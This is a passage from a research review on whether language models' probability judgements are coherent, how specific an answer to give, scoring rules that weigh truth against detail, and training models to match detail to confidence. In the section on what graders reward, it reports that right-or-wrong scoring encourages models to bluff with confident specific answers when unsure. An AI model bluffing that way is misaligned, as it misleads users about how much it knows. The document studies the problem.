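Incoherence rose when the claims had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar added claims about two stocks at once, such as "stock A falls sharply and stock B rises slightly". Incoherence increased, but adding claims can never reduce the measure, because it only gives the bettor more choices. They therefore compared sets of eight claims that differed only in how closely the claims were connected. In the linked sets, four joint claims together made up one of the single-stock claims, as "Paris" and "Lyon" make up "France". In the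 dispersed sets, each joint claim belonged to a different single-stock claim. Incoherence was on average 0.001 higher in the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks. Nested claims are connected in the same way, so a model that seems coherent on loosely related questions may do worse on them.

### Two-step questions

Matta and colleagues tested entailment with factual questions that take two steps to answer. One such question might be "In which country was the author of this novel born?" The first step is to identify the author, and the second is to find the author's country of birth. Someone who can answer the whole question this way can also answer the second step when told who the author is, so confidence in the answer to the whole question should be no higher than confidence in the answer to the second step.

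The main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. When Matta and colleagues measured its confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that matched the most common one, it violated the rule on 31.0% of questions. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the rate was 4.9%.

The lower rate does not mean the stated numbers were more coherent. Nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, and a model that rates every answer at 1 never rates one above another. These extreme numbers did not follow the rule that confidence in rival answers to a question should add up to 1. They missed that total by 5.1 on average, about as much as if the model had rated each of six rival answers at almost 1. They were also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for the sampled shares.

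Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. A model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it rates every answer at 0.60, even if it gives 0.60 to both "Paris" and "Cairo" when asked about the same person. Matta and colleagues report that common ways of improving calibration left violations of the probability rules unchanged.

Their detailed results are more mixed. Asking a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22%. The gap between its confidence in the whole answer and the product of its confidences in the two steps also fell by 41%, but the model remained just as sensitive to rewording. Training another model on human feedback improved calibration slightly but widened the same gap by 15%, so calibration can improve while coherence gets worse.

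The main violation rate is also less certain for other models. Matta and colleagues report rates from 14% to 40% for five of them, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Standard errors of that size correspond to only about 14 to 40 usable questions per model.

### Other tests of entailment

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used forecasting questions with nested thresholds. For example, if Nvidia's share price closes below $140 on some day in 2026, it also closes below $150. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 90% probability to a close below $140 but only 80% to a close below $150, which allows a sure profit of 0.05. The study also tested whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and whether two wordings of a claim get the same probability.

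*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Each of the 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three, so "the label is A" entailed "the label is not B". *JevBench* (2026) tested several models of Jev's type on thresholds and words such as "all" and "some". *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether five general models ever gave "A and B" a higher probability than "A".

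| Test | How the models answered | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Matta and colleagues, two steps | Sampled answers | 31.0% |
| Matta and colleagues, two steps | Stated confidence | 4.9% |
| Filbry and colleagues, three rules | Stated, in separate chats | Over 50% for almost every model and rule |
| Li and colleagues, labels | Jev's probabilities | 8.4%, by more than 0.05 |
| Li and colleagues, labels | Qwen's token probabilities | 14.5%, by more than 0.05 |
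| *JevBench*, thresholds and quantifiers | Models of Jev's type | 4% to 79% |
| *OptimismBench*, conjunctions | Five general models | 0% to 10% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in strictness. Filbry and colleagues count violations of any size, and each of their threshold scenarios has six nested claims, so a scenario fails if even one of its 15 pairs is reversed. The rates shown for Li and colleagues exclude violations of 0.05 or less. Exact coherence is the strictest standard. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which takes probabilities from models' internal representations, no model met it in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area.

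Other tests are too easy. The probability that two claims are both true must be at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1. If a model gives the claims probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, this minimum is −0.10, so no answer can be too low. *JevBench* notes that a similar minimum for longer lists of claims was zero or less in 84% of its tests, so passing them showed little about the model.

In *OptimismBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no conjunction errors in English. But on a second set of questions, where probabilities should move in one direction as some quantity grows, all five models tested, including these three, broke the order between 28% and 33% of the time.

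### Does a violation show an incoherent belief?

Matta and colleagues point out that a violation can occur because the model's credences are incoherent or because the method of measuring them is unfaithful. Several features of these experiments make the second explanation plausible.

Most of the tests put each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. Matta and colleagues correctly argue that coherence still applies across sessions. If someone gives the probability of rain tomorrow in one conversation and the probability of rain and cold tomorrow in another, the second must not exceed the first. But models are much more coherent when they see the questions together. When Filbry and colleagues kept all the questions in one chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma-4-31B had only one violation in 30 scenarios. When Andrews and Sarkar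 asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.

The models can evidently apply the rules, but they seem to lack a fixed credence that they bring to every conversation. Coherent probabilities within a chat do not establish that a model has a fixed credence even there, since it can choose each new number to fit the numbers already in the chat. The incoherence between sessions is what matters for people who ask related questions on different days.

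The wording of the request also has large effects. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes that should have made no difference, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes increased incoherence, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from a remark that the user felt optimistic and an uninformed guess of 70%. If a guess pulls some answers towards 70% more than others, the answers can become incoherent even if the model had coherent credences without it.

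The direction of the error can depend on how the probabilities are extracted. Li and colleagues asked Qwen for the probability of a statement and of its negation, which should sum to 1. The token probabilities summed to 0.26 less than 1 on average, while the probabilities the model wrote out summed to 0.05 more than 1. The two methods therefore can't both be accurate measures of the same credences.

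Random variation is easier to check. Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time, so chance explains little of the model's incoherence. Li and colleagues found that Jev's errors on negation were about five times as large as random variation between repeated answers would produce.

Chance is a more serious problem for the 31% rate. Suppose that, for both the whole question and the second step, a model would give its leading answer in 75% of samples, which respects the rule. With 16 independent samples for each, the whole question would still get the higher share 42% of the time. Most pairs of questions probably differ more than this, which would make accidental violations rarer. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are not sampling noise because they became clearer with more samples, but the result they cite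 is about rewording, not entailment.

The two-step questions also allow shortcuts. A novel's French title may suggest that its author was born in France, even to a model that cannot name the author. The second question gives only the author's name, so the model does not have that clue and may reasonably be less confident.

A mistake about the first step can have the same effect. Suppose a model is wrong about who wrote the novel. It has a credence of 0.90 that the author is a certain writer, and it knows that this writer was born in Italy, so its credence in "Italy" for the whole question is at least 0.90. If it is then told the name of the real author, about whom it knows little, it might give its best answer a credence of only 0.50. The test counts this as a violation, but the credences are coherent because the second one depends on information that the model did not have before. Limiting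 the test to questions where the model is already sure of the correct first step would largely avoid the problem.

Language models may also be incoherent because they learn to predict text. Dragonevskiy shows that perfect prediction can require different answers in different contexts. Suppose half of all authors write that someone was born in Paris and half deny it. The first group writes 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor would give "Paris" a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after an informal one, even though the style of a question has no bearing on where the person was born. A bettor could use the difference to make a sure profit of 0.20 per unit staked. More data would not remove the difference, because both probabilities already predict the text correctly.

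A violation makes a model's probabilities unsafe to combine, even though it doesn't prove that the model has incoherent beliefs. Someone who receives 0.60 for "Paris" and 0.50 for "France" cannot use both, whatever caused the conflict.

### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the sure profit as a penalty during training. A program can calculate this penalty without knowing which claims are true, so training examples would be easy to produce, even for questions that nobody can answer yet. Training can also improve coherence without targeting it. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations.

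Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, directly penalising the profit a bettor could make from two kinds of bets: on a claim and its negation, and on the same claim in two question formats. In the first experiment, the typical profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only to answer questions. But two of the four training runs went wrong. The model avoided the penalty either by giving nearly every claim a probability of 0.5 or by becoming extremely confident in answers that were consistent with one another but no longer tracked the truth.

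Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers made good results much more common. Eight of ten runs were stable, and the typical profit on negations was 0.0015. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, against 83.2% without the coherence penalty. The Brier score alone also reduced errors on negations, but it did not reduce conflicts between question formats, so the betting penalty was responsible for reducing those conflicts.

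The benefit extended to a kind of entailment that the training had not included: for example, if mountain A is higher than B, and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average profit from bets on such chains fell to 0.0015, from 0.0036 before any training. This is encouraging for nested claims, but the test questions came from the same kinds of templates as the training questions. With a larger model, one of four runs again lost its accuracy. A later trial with adjusted settings avoided this in all four runs, but four runs are too few to show that the new settings reliably prevent it.

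One could instead keep the model unchanged and replace its answers with the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy found that this raised accuracy on pairs of claims and negations from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs with different wordings. Making two answers agree can reduce accuracy by moving the better answer towards the worse one.

GPT-OSS-120B was almost coherent when given all the claims together, so Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training might teach models to consider related claims before answering a single question. A model asked about "France" would then first work out its credences in "Paris" and "Lyon" and add them.

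### Coherent answers can be false or dishonest

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. A model that is certain a person was born in Cairo is also coherent, even if the person was born in Paris.

A model can also pass with uninformative answers. In the test by Li and colleagues, it could satisfy every rule by assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three labels and 2/3 to each negation on every item, regardless of the item's content.

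Coherence and accuracy were strongly correlated across the 15 models, so high incoherence in current models is a useful warning of inaccuracy before the outcomes are known. But the correlation may not hold for models trained to be coherent, since Dragonevskiy's failed runs produced highly coherent models whose probabilities no longer tracked the truth.

Coherence is no better as a test of honesty, because the measure compares a model's reports only with one another, not with its actual credences. Suppose the model in the birthplace example, whose credence in "Paris" is 0.50, reported 0.05 for Paris, 0.05 for Lyon, 0.10 for Milan and 0.80 for Cairo. If it also reported 0.10 for "France" and 0.20 for "Europe", its incoherence would be zero. A strictly proper score would create an incentive to report its actual credences, but only if someone eventually finds out where the person was born.

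## Choosing how specific an answer to give

Most people who ask where someone was born want a place, not a list of probabilities. A model with the credences in the example therefore has to choose one answer from "Paris", "France", "Europe" and "somewhere". Each answer is less likely to be wrong than the one before it, but also less useful.

An answer chosen only for its truth would be "somewhere", and one chosen only for its content would be the contradiction "both Paris and Cairo". In *Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Levi (2005) concludes that in inquiry generally, someone who wanted only to avoid error would never accept anything new, while someone who wanted only information would have to contradict themselves.

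### Rules that weigh truth against content

A simple compromise dates from 1962. Accepting a true claim gains its content, and accepting a false one loses the same amount. The philosopher Hempel (1981), in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, recalls proposing this measure under the name "epistemic utility". If P is the credence in a claim, then

expected utility = P × cont − (1 − P) × cont = cont × (2P − 1)

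With equal weights on the four cities, the values are as follows.

| Claim | Credence | cont | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Europe | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Somewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Paris and Cairo | 0 | 1 | −1 |

"France" has the highest score. Weighting by credence also removes the contradiction paradox from the choice of answer. A contradiction has the most content, but it is certain to be false, so it loses all of that content and gets the lowest possible score.

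Hempel came to consider the resulting rule unreasonable, partly because it leads to the lottery paradox. Any claim with some content and a credence above 0.5 has positive expected utility, so someone who judged claims one at a time would accept them all. If the four cities were equally likely, they would accept "not Paris", "not Lyon", "not Milan" and "not Cairo", which together rule out every city. A model that asserts only one claim avoids this problem, but it could still contradict itself over several conversations.

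Levi's own rule has an adjustable weight on content. An answer's score is a weighted average of its truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and its content. Truth gets at least half the weight, so that no false answer can score higher than a true one. After rescaling, the expected score of a claim A is

P(A) − q × M(A)

Here M works like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's logical probability, so the content of A is 1 − M(A). The number q is the weight on content divided by the weight on truth. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents how bold the inquirer is.

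Both terms are sums over cities, so one can apply the rule to each city separately and reject those with a credence below q times their weight. With a weight of 0.25 for each city and q = 0.9, the threshold is 0.225. Milan and Cairo fall below it, which leaves "France". With q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.125 and only Cairo falls below it, which leaves "Europe". The rule never yields "Paris" in this example, because even at q = 1 Lyon's credence of 0.25 only equals the threshold, and Levi breaks ties by keeping more possibilities open.

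The weights in M can be unequal, reflecting whatever the inquirer values in an answer, such as simplicity or explanatory power. If the three countries, rather than the four cities, have equal weight, Milan's threshold at q = 0.5 rises to 0.167, and the recommended answer changes from "Europe" to "France". Levi stresses that M is generally different from the inquirer's credences. If they were the same, every claim would score (1 − q) × P(A), and for any q below 1 the best answer would again be "somewhere".

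A contradiction scores 0 − 0 = 0, which is never better than "somewhere", which scores 1 − q. But at q = 0.9 the contradiction scores higher than "Cairo", which scores −0.125 even though "Cairo" could be true and a contradiction could not. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) object to this ranking in *Good Guesses* and offer a rule that avoids it.

Their starting point is how people guess. A student has offers from four law schools, and past choices suggest probabilities of 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where the student will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange one, even though its probability is 62%. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard". Dorst and Mandelkern explain this pattern with the formula

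expected value = P(A) × J^s

where s is the share of the finest answers that A excludes and J, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser values information. A true guess is worth J^s and a false one is worth nothing. With J = 3, "France" scores 1.30, "Europe" 1.18, "Paris" 1.14 and "somewhere" 1. A contradiction scores 0, and every claim with some chance of being true scores more.

Under this rule, the best guess never includes one of the most specific answers while leaving out a more probable one. "Paris or Milan" excludes as many cities as "France" but is less likely to be true, so it cannot be the best guess. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) describes a similar trade-off without assigning utilities to guesses.

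Dorst and Mandelkern also use their formula to explain a well-known violation of the entailment rule. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told subjects about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. The first claim entails the second, so it cannot be more probable, but it can be a better guess. If Linda is 80% likely to be a feminist whatever her job, the first claim has the higher expected value once J exceeds 2.44. Similarly, a language model asked for the probability of "Paris" might instead rate how good a guess it is, and could then put it above "France" without having incoherent credences.

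All these rules depend on which answers count as finest. Suppose the finest answers include the 20 districts of Paris instead of Paris itself, and the model's credence of 0.5 in Paris is split evenly among them. Each district then has a credence of 0.025, so Lyon, with 0.25, is the most probable finest answer. For a large enough J, the best guess is "Lyon", although Paris is twice as likely. Levi's rule with equal weights and q = 0.9 would reject every district of Paris.

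Yes-or-no questions raise a related difficulty. Suppose a student is more likely to go to Yale than to any other school, but probably won't go there. "Yale" is then a good answer to "where will the student go?", but "no" is the better answer to "will the student go to Yale?". *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that two plausible requirements conflict here. A best guess should be the most likely answer, and guesses should agree when one entails another. A user who asked a model both questions would get contradictory answers, even if the model followed the rule perfectly.

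### What graders reward

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing, because a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The birthday is in autumn, but they point out that models that bluff usually give a specific date rather than a season.

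Right-or-wrong grading fails in one of two ways, depending on whether vaguer answers count as correct. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "France" 0.75, "Europe" 0.90 and "somewhere" 1. If only the correct city counts, "Paris" has an expected score of 0.50 and the vaguer answers 0, so the model should guess "Paris". If any true answer counts, the expected scores equal the probabilities, so the model should answer "somewhere". To make "France" the best answer, a grader has to give vaguer true answers some credit, but less than specific ones. For example, if a true "Paris" earns 1 point, "France" 0.8, "Europe" 0.5 and "somewhere" 0, the expected scores are 0.50, 0.60, 0.45 and 0. But a model never gains by saying "I don't know" unless wrong answers score lower than "I don't know" does.

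Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few tests for false statements would help, because the main tests would still reward guessing. They want to change how the main tests are scored.

In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues introduced a question set called Granola-EQ to give answers credit for detail. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) describes each question as having several correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. If the question is who wrote *The Golden Gate*, the answers are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". Yona and colleagues also proposed a method called DRAG, which samples several answers and has the model combine them into the most specific answer consistent with them all. Their scoring gave finer correct answers more credit, but it scored errors the same as abstentions.

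Ellinger and Groh penalise errors. Their score for a correct answer is the share of the original uncertainty that it removes:

gain = log(possibilities before ÷ possibilities left) ÷ log(possibilities before ÷ possibilities left by the finest answer)

A correct answer scores its gain, an incorrect answer scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0. With four equally weighted cities, an answer's gain is its inf, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information, divided by the inf of "Paris".

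| Answer | Credence | Gain | Expected score, errors −1 | Expected score, errors 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Europe | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.087 | 0.187 |
| I don't know | | | 0 | 0 |

The penalty changes the best answer from "Paris" to "France" and makes "Paris" no better than abstaining. Under the penalty, a model should answer "Paris" only if its credence in "Paris" is at least three quarters of its credence in "France", and here the ratio is two thirds.

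In their experiments, Ellinger and Groh based the scores for places on how many of 1,092 cities remain once the continent, country or region is known. The average gain is 0.18 for a continent, 0.51 for a country and 1 for a city. For dates, they started from a window of a thousand years, so a century has a gain of 0.18, a year 0.54 and a day 1.

### Training a model to match detail to confidence

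Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. They used the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 well-known people, and built the training answers for each model from that model's own samples:

1. Ask the model the same question 20 times at temperature 1.
2. Work out what each answer implies at every level. "14 March 1879", for example, also implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.
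3. Find the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share.
4. Rewrite the model's answers to state that value and nothing finer. If at least 16 answers are usable but they share no value at any level, the training answer is "I don't know".

These steps don't use the correct answer. The aim is to teach a model to state what it already reliably produces rather than new facts. A small second set of training answers came from Granola-EQ. For this set, the model passed a level if it rated the correct answer above 20 wrong ones, and the training used the finest level it passed without failing a coarser one.

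In the birthplace example, 20 samples would name Paris 10 times on average, a French city 15 times and a European city 18 times. The training answer would therefore usually be "Europe", although Ellinger and Groh's own score favours "France". With only 20 samples, chance also affects the answer. If the samples are independent, the procedure produces "Europe" about 54% of the time, "France" 41%, "I don't know" 4% and "Paris" less than 1%.

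The training answers differed greatly between models. The smallest model, LFM2.5, had 3,418 answers about dates and places, of which only 89 gave an exact day and 748 were "I don't know". The largest, Gemma 4, had 4,339, of which 1,318 gave an exact day and 105 were "I don't know".

The table shows average scores on people who were not in the training data, with each error scored as −1. "Fixed level" means the original model's answers, reduced to the single level of detail, such as the year or the country, that scored best in hindsight.

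| Model (parameters) | Dates: before | Dates: after | Dates: fixed level | Places: before | Places: after | Places: fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2 billion) | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

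Training helped the three smaller models in both subjects. They also did at least as well as the fixed level, so they had learned more than just to be vaguer about everything. Gemma improved only on dates, where cutting its answers back to the year would have worked better. On places, Gemma got its best result, 0.33, without training, when instructed to give a broader answer if unsure of the details. DRAG also beat training on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 samples for every new question.

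The 16-out-of-20 rule may have been too loose for Gemma. On a separate set of questions, the training answers about dates would have scored 0.36 on average if all 20 samples had to agree, compared with 0.26 under the rule used. The two averages are not quite comparable because the stricter rule covered slightly fewer questions. Ellinger and Groh did not retrain the model to test whether the stricter rule works better.

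Much of the benefit depends on the penalty for errors. When errors scored 0, all four models did worse on places after training, with Ministral falling from 0.44 to 0.11. A developer who used such a test to choose between the two versions of Ministral would keep the earlier one, which guesses, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

Before training, Gemma said the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991. After training, it said only April 1991, which is correct. But agreement among samples doesn't guarantee truth. All 20 of Gemma's samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, and the trained model repeated that year, though he was born in 1893. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but nothing in the samples indicated that the model should give such a broad answer.

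On questions about other subjects, all four models were more likely to give a vaguer answer than before training if the original model had been less confident. It is less clear whether the new answers were better. Ellinger and Groh compared answers on kinds of question that were not in the training, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. The smaller models' new answers usually ranked above their old ones, but Gemma's usually ranked below, mostly because it had replaced an abstention with an error. A generic reply such as "an author" beat every model's answers more often than it lost to them, both before and after training, because the comparison considers detail only when both answers are correct.

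The experiments were also limited to one main training run per model and to English questions. They relied on an outside database to work out what a place name implies, and so assumed that a model that names a city also knows its country. The scoring couldn't handle answers such as "Paris or Lyon". That matters when the most likely answers don't share a convenient name, for example if all the credence were on Paris and Cairo.

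### A guarantee for vaguer answers

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) combines sampling with a statistical test to give users some assurance about how often the vaguer answers will be true.

The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of similarity, forming larger and larger sets. A language model then writes a claim for each set that is meant to cover everything in the set and nothing outside it. In the birthplace example, the sets might be Paris (50 samples), Paris and Lyon (75), and all three European cities (90), with the claims "Paris", "France" and "Europe". A single threshold determines which claim the system gives. If the threshold is 80 samples, the system answers "Europe", because that claim belongs to the smallest set with at least 80.

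The method adds similar answers before common ones because the resulting set is easier to describe. If the leading answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appeared in more samples. A set containing 2020 and 2016 would be awkward to summarise, as would one containing Paris and Cairo.

To choose the threshold, Jiang and colleagues use a set of calibration questions with known answers. The user first decides what error rate is acceptable, say 20%. For each possible threshold, a statistical test checks whether the results on the calibration questions are good enough to rule out a higher error rate. The system uses only thresholds that pass. The guarantee has the form

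P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the acceptable error rate and α is the chance that the calibration questions were misleading.

This guarantee requires the calibration questions and the later ones to be independent draws from the same source, so a threshold chosen on trivia questions carries no guarantee for medical ones. The calibration answers must also be graded correctly, and in these experiments a language model graded them. The guarantee holds even if the model's credences are inaccurate or the claims are not properly nested.

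The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. A system could stay within a 20% error limit while being wrong about most obscure people, if it were right about nearly all famous people and few users asked about obscure ones. The guarantee also concerns only whether answers are true, not how specific they are, so a system that always answered "somewhere" would satisfy it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two sets of factual questions. They used half of each set for calibration. On the other half, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer and stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, accuracy was close to the guaranteed minimum, so the answers were not much vaguer than necessary. With the method, Llama 3 was also more accurate on SimpleQA than the much stronger GPT-4o, which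 scored 38.2%, but the comparison favors Llama 3 because its grader accepted vaguer answers.

Models can fail when asked to write a vaguer version of a claim. When Jiang and colleagues told Llama 3 to be less specific, it tended to write "someone" or "something". They then trained it on their own examples. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, the trained model kept the year when asked for moderate confidence. When asked for higher confidence, it wrote that Díaz was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". The original date does not entail this, so the sentence is a new claim that could be false even if the date is right.

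### When a vague answer misleads

A true answer can mislead if listeners infer something false from it. On the standard account of conversation, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker should give the most informative relevant answer that they are certain of. A listener who expects this will take "France" to mean that the model cannot reliably name the city. That is correct if the model's credence in "Paris" is 0.50. But if its credence is 0.99 and it answers "France" only because errors carry a heavy penalty, the listener will wrongly conclude that it cannot reliably name the city.

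The standard account is also very demanding. In the example, the model gives every city some credence, so it is certain only of "somewhere". *Inference Equivalence and Quotient Coding* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) applies a similarly strict standard to images and other measurements, counting a claim as valid only if it holds in every state the data allow. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that ordinary speakers follow a looser rule and state their best guess. People say "it'll be Biden or Bernie" about an election without being certain. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, a plain "Paris" doesn't imply certainty, and a plain "France" doesn't imply that the speaker has no view about the city. Listeners then depend on phrases such as "surely" or "I'd guess" to tell how confident the speaker is.

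An answer at two levels of specificity can be more informative than either level alone. "Certainly France, probably Paris" would suit a model that had ruled out Milan and Cairo, leaving "Paris" with a credence of two thirds. With the original credences, "certainly" would overstate 0.75, so "probably France, perhaps Paris" would be more honest. Both versions show where the confidence drops, unlike a single hedge. In Ellinger and Groh's example, "probably March 10, 1879", it is unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

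The second level is most useful when the model gives one of the more specific answers a clearly higher probability than the others. If Paris and Lyon were equally likely, adding "perhaps Paris" would wrongly suggest that Paris was more likely, and "France" alone would be better.

Models and people use words such as "probably" differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took numerical values for 115 such expressions from earlier studies of people, with an average of 336 ratings per expression, and used them to interpret the hedges in models' answers. In seven of eight tests, the values helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But GPT-4o's hedges on one set of school mathematics problems did this worse than chance, and models often used "possible" when they were much more confident than a person using the word would be. A reader who takes "possibly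 Paris" in the human sense may therefore trust the answer too little.

Having the model state probabilities avoids this ambiguity. "France 75%, Paris 50%" is longer than "France", but a strictly proper score can reward the model for reporting both probabilities honestly. A score for a single asserted claim instead rewards the model for choosing which claim to assert given the grader's penalties.

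### Who should set the trade-off

Changing the setting of any adjustable rule can move the answer along the series even if the model's credences stay the same. The table shows the best answer for each range of settings, with equal weights on the four cities.

| Best answer | Levi's q | Dorst and Mandelkern's J | Penalty for errors in Ellinger and Groh's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhere, or "I don't know" | 0 to 0.4 | 1 to 1.52 | Above 1.87 |
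| Europe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.52 to 2.07 | 1.25 to 1.87 |
| France | 0.6 to 1 | 2.07 to 5.06 | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Paris | Never | Above 5.06 | Below 0.5 |

Hempel recounts a similar argument among philosophers of science in the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. In an example that Hempel adapted from Rudner, a company has to decide whether a batch of tablets is safe and effective. Given the test results, the probability that it is safe and effective is 0.75, the same as for "France". But releasing a bad batch could poison people, so with the utilities that Hempel assigns, releasing the batch has an expected value of −100 and withholding it +30. The same probability might be enough to release a batch of belt buckles.

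Richard Jeffrey replied that one hypothesis can serve many purposes. The tablets might be for a sick child or a sick pet, so no single level of evidence is right for both. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

Jeffrey's argument applies strongly to language models because their developers cannot know what each user will do with an answer. A quiz player loses nothing by guessing "Paris", but someone about to travel to a city archive could waste a trip if the guess is wrong. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed penalty of −1 does not reflect this difference. Jiang and colleagues' method at least lets someone choose the acceptable error rate.

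But Hempel also notes that textbooks state physical laws without attaching probabilities to them, and many users likewise want a plain answer. A developer therefore has to choose a default, and the most defensible choice is one that users can change, with the credences available on request. The setting should affect only which claim the model asserts. A user who asks how likely "Paris" is should get 50% whether the model is set to answer boldly or cautiously.

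## Long answers made of many connected claims

A biography, unlike a birthplace, contains dozens of claims. Even if each claim in a model's answer has a sensible level of detail, small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole answer.

### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagined an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author admits in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief can be rational even when the whole set is not. On this view, the author ought to change some of the beliefs, which Makinson called a "perhaps unwelcome" implication.

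An author can coherently think that each claim in a book is probably true and that the book probably contains an error. If the book makes 20 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.95 in each, the credence that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The belief that the book contains an error conflicts with what the author says only when the author asserts all 20 claims without qualification, as a language model usually does in a biography.

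The figure of 0.36 assumes that the claims are independent. In every row of the table below, each of the 20 claims has a credence of 0.95, so the expected number of errors is one.

| How the errors are connected | All 20 true | At least 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is wrong, and it could be any of them | 0 | 0 |
| The claims are independent | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| The claims are all true or all false | 0.95 | 0.05 |

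The last row might describe a biography that confuses two people with the same name.

### Adding up uncertainties

The theorem that makes "France" no more uncertain than "Paris" also covers valid arguments with many premises, so it limits how bad things can get:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n)

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The conclusion's probability of being false is therefore no more than the probability that at least one premise is false, which is no more than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. The sum can be higher because it counts cases with several false premises more than once.

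The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, studied when the worst case can occur. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, capped at 1. For 20 claims, each with probability 0.95, that sum is 1, and the first row of the table shows the worst case.

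Conclusions that don't need every premise to be true are safer. In one of Adams and Levine's examples, 1,000 survey records each list a different person as a Democrat, and each record has an uncertainty of 0.02. "All 1,000 are Democrats" could have a probability of zero. But "more than 900 are Democrats" has an uncertainty of at most 0.20, however the errors are connected. This is because the expected number of wrong records is 20, and a more than 20% chance of 100 or more errors would make it higher. By the same reasoning, a model that assigns a credence of 0.95 to each of 20 claims can assign at least 0.80 to the claim that at least 16 are true. If the claims are independent, that credence is 0.997.

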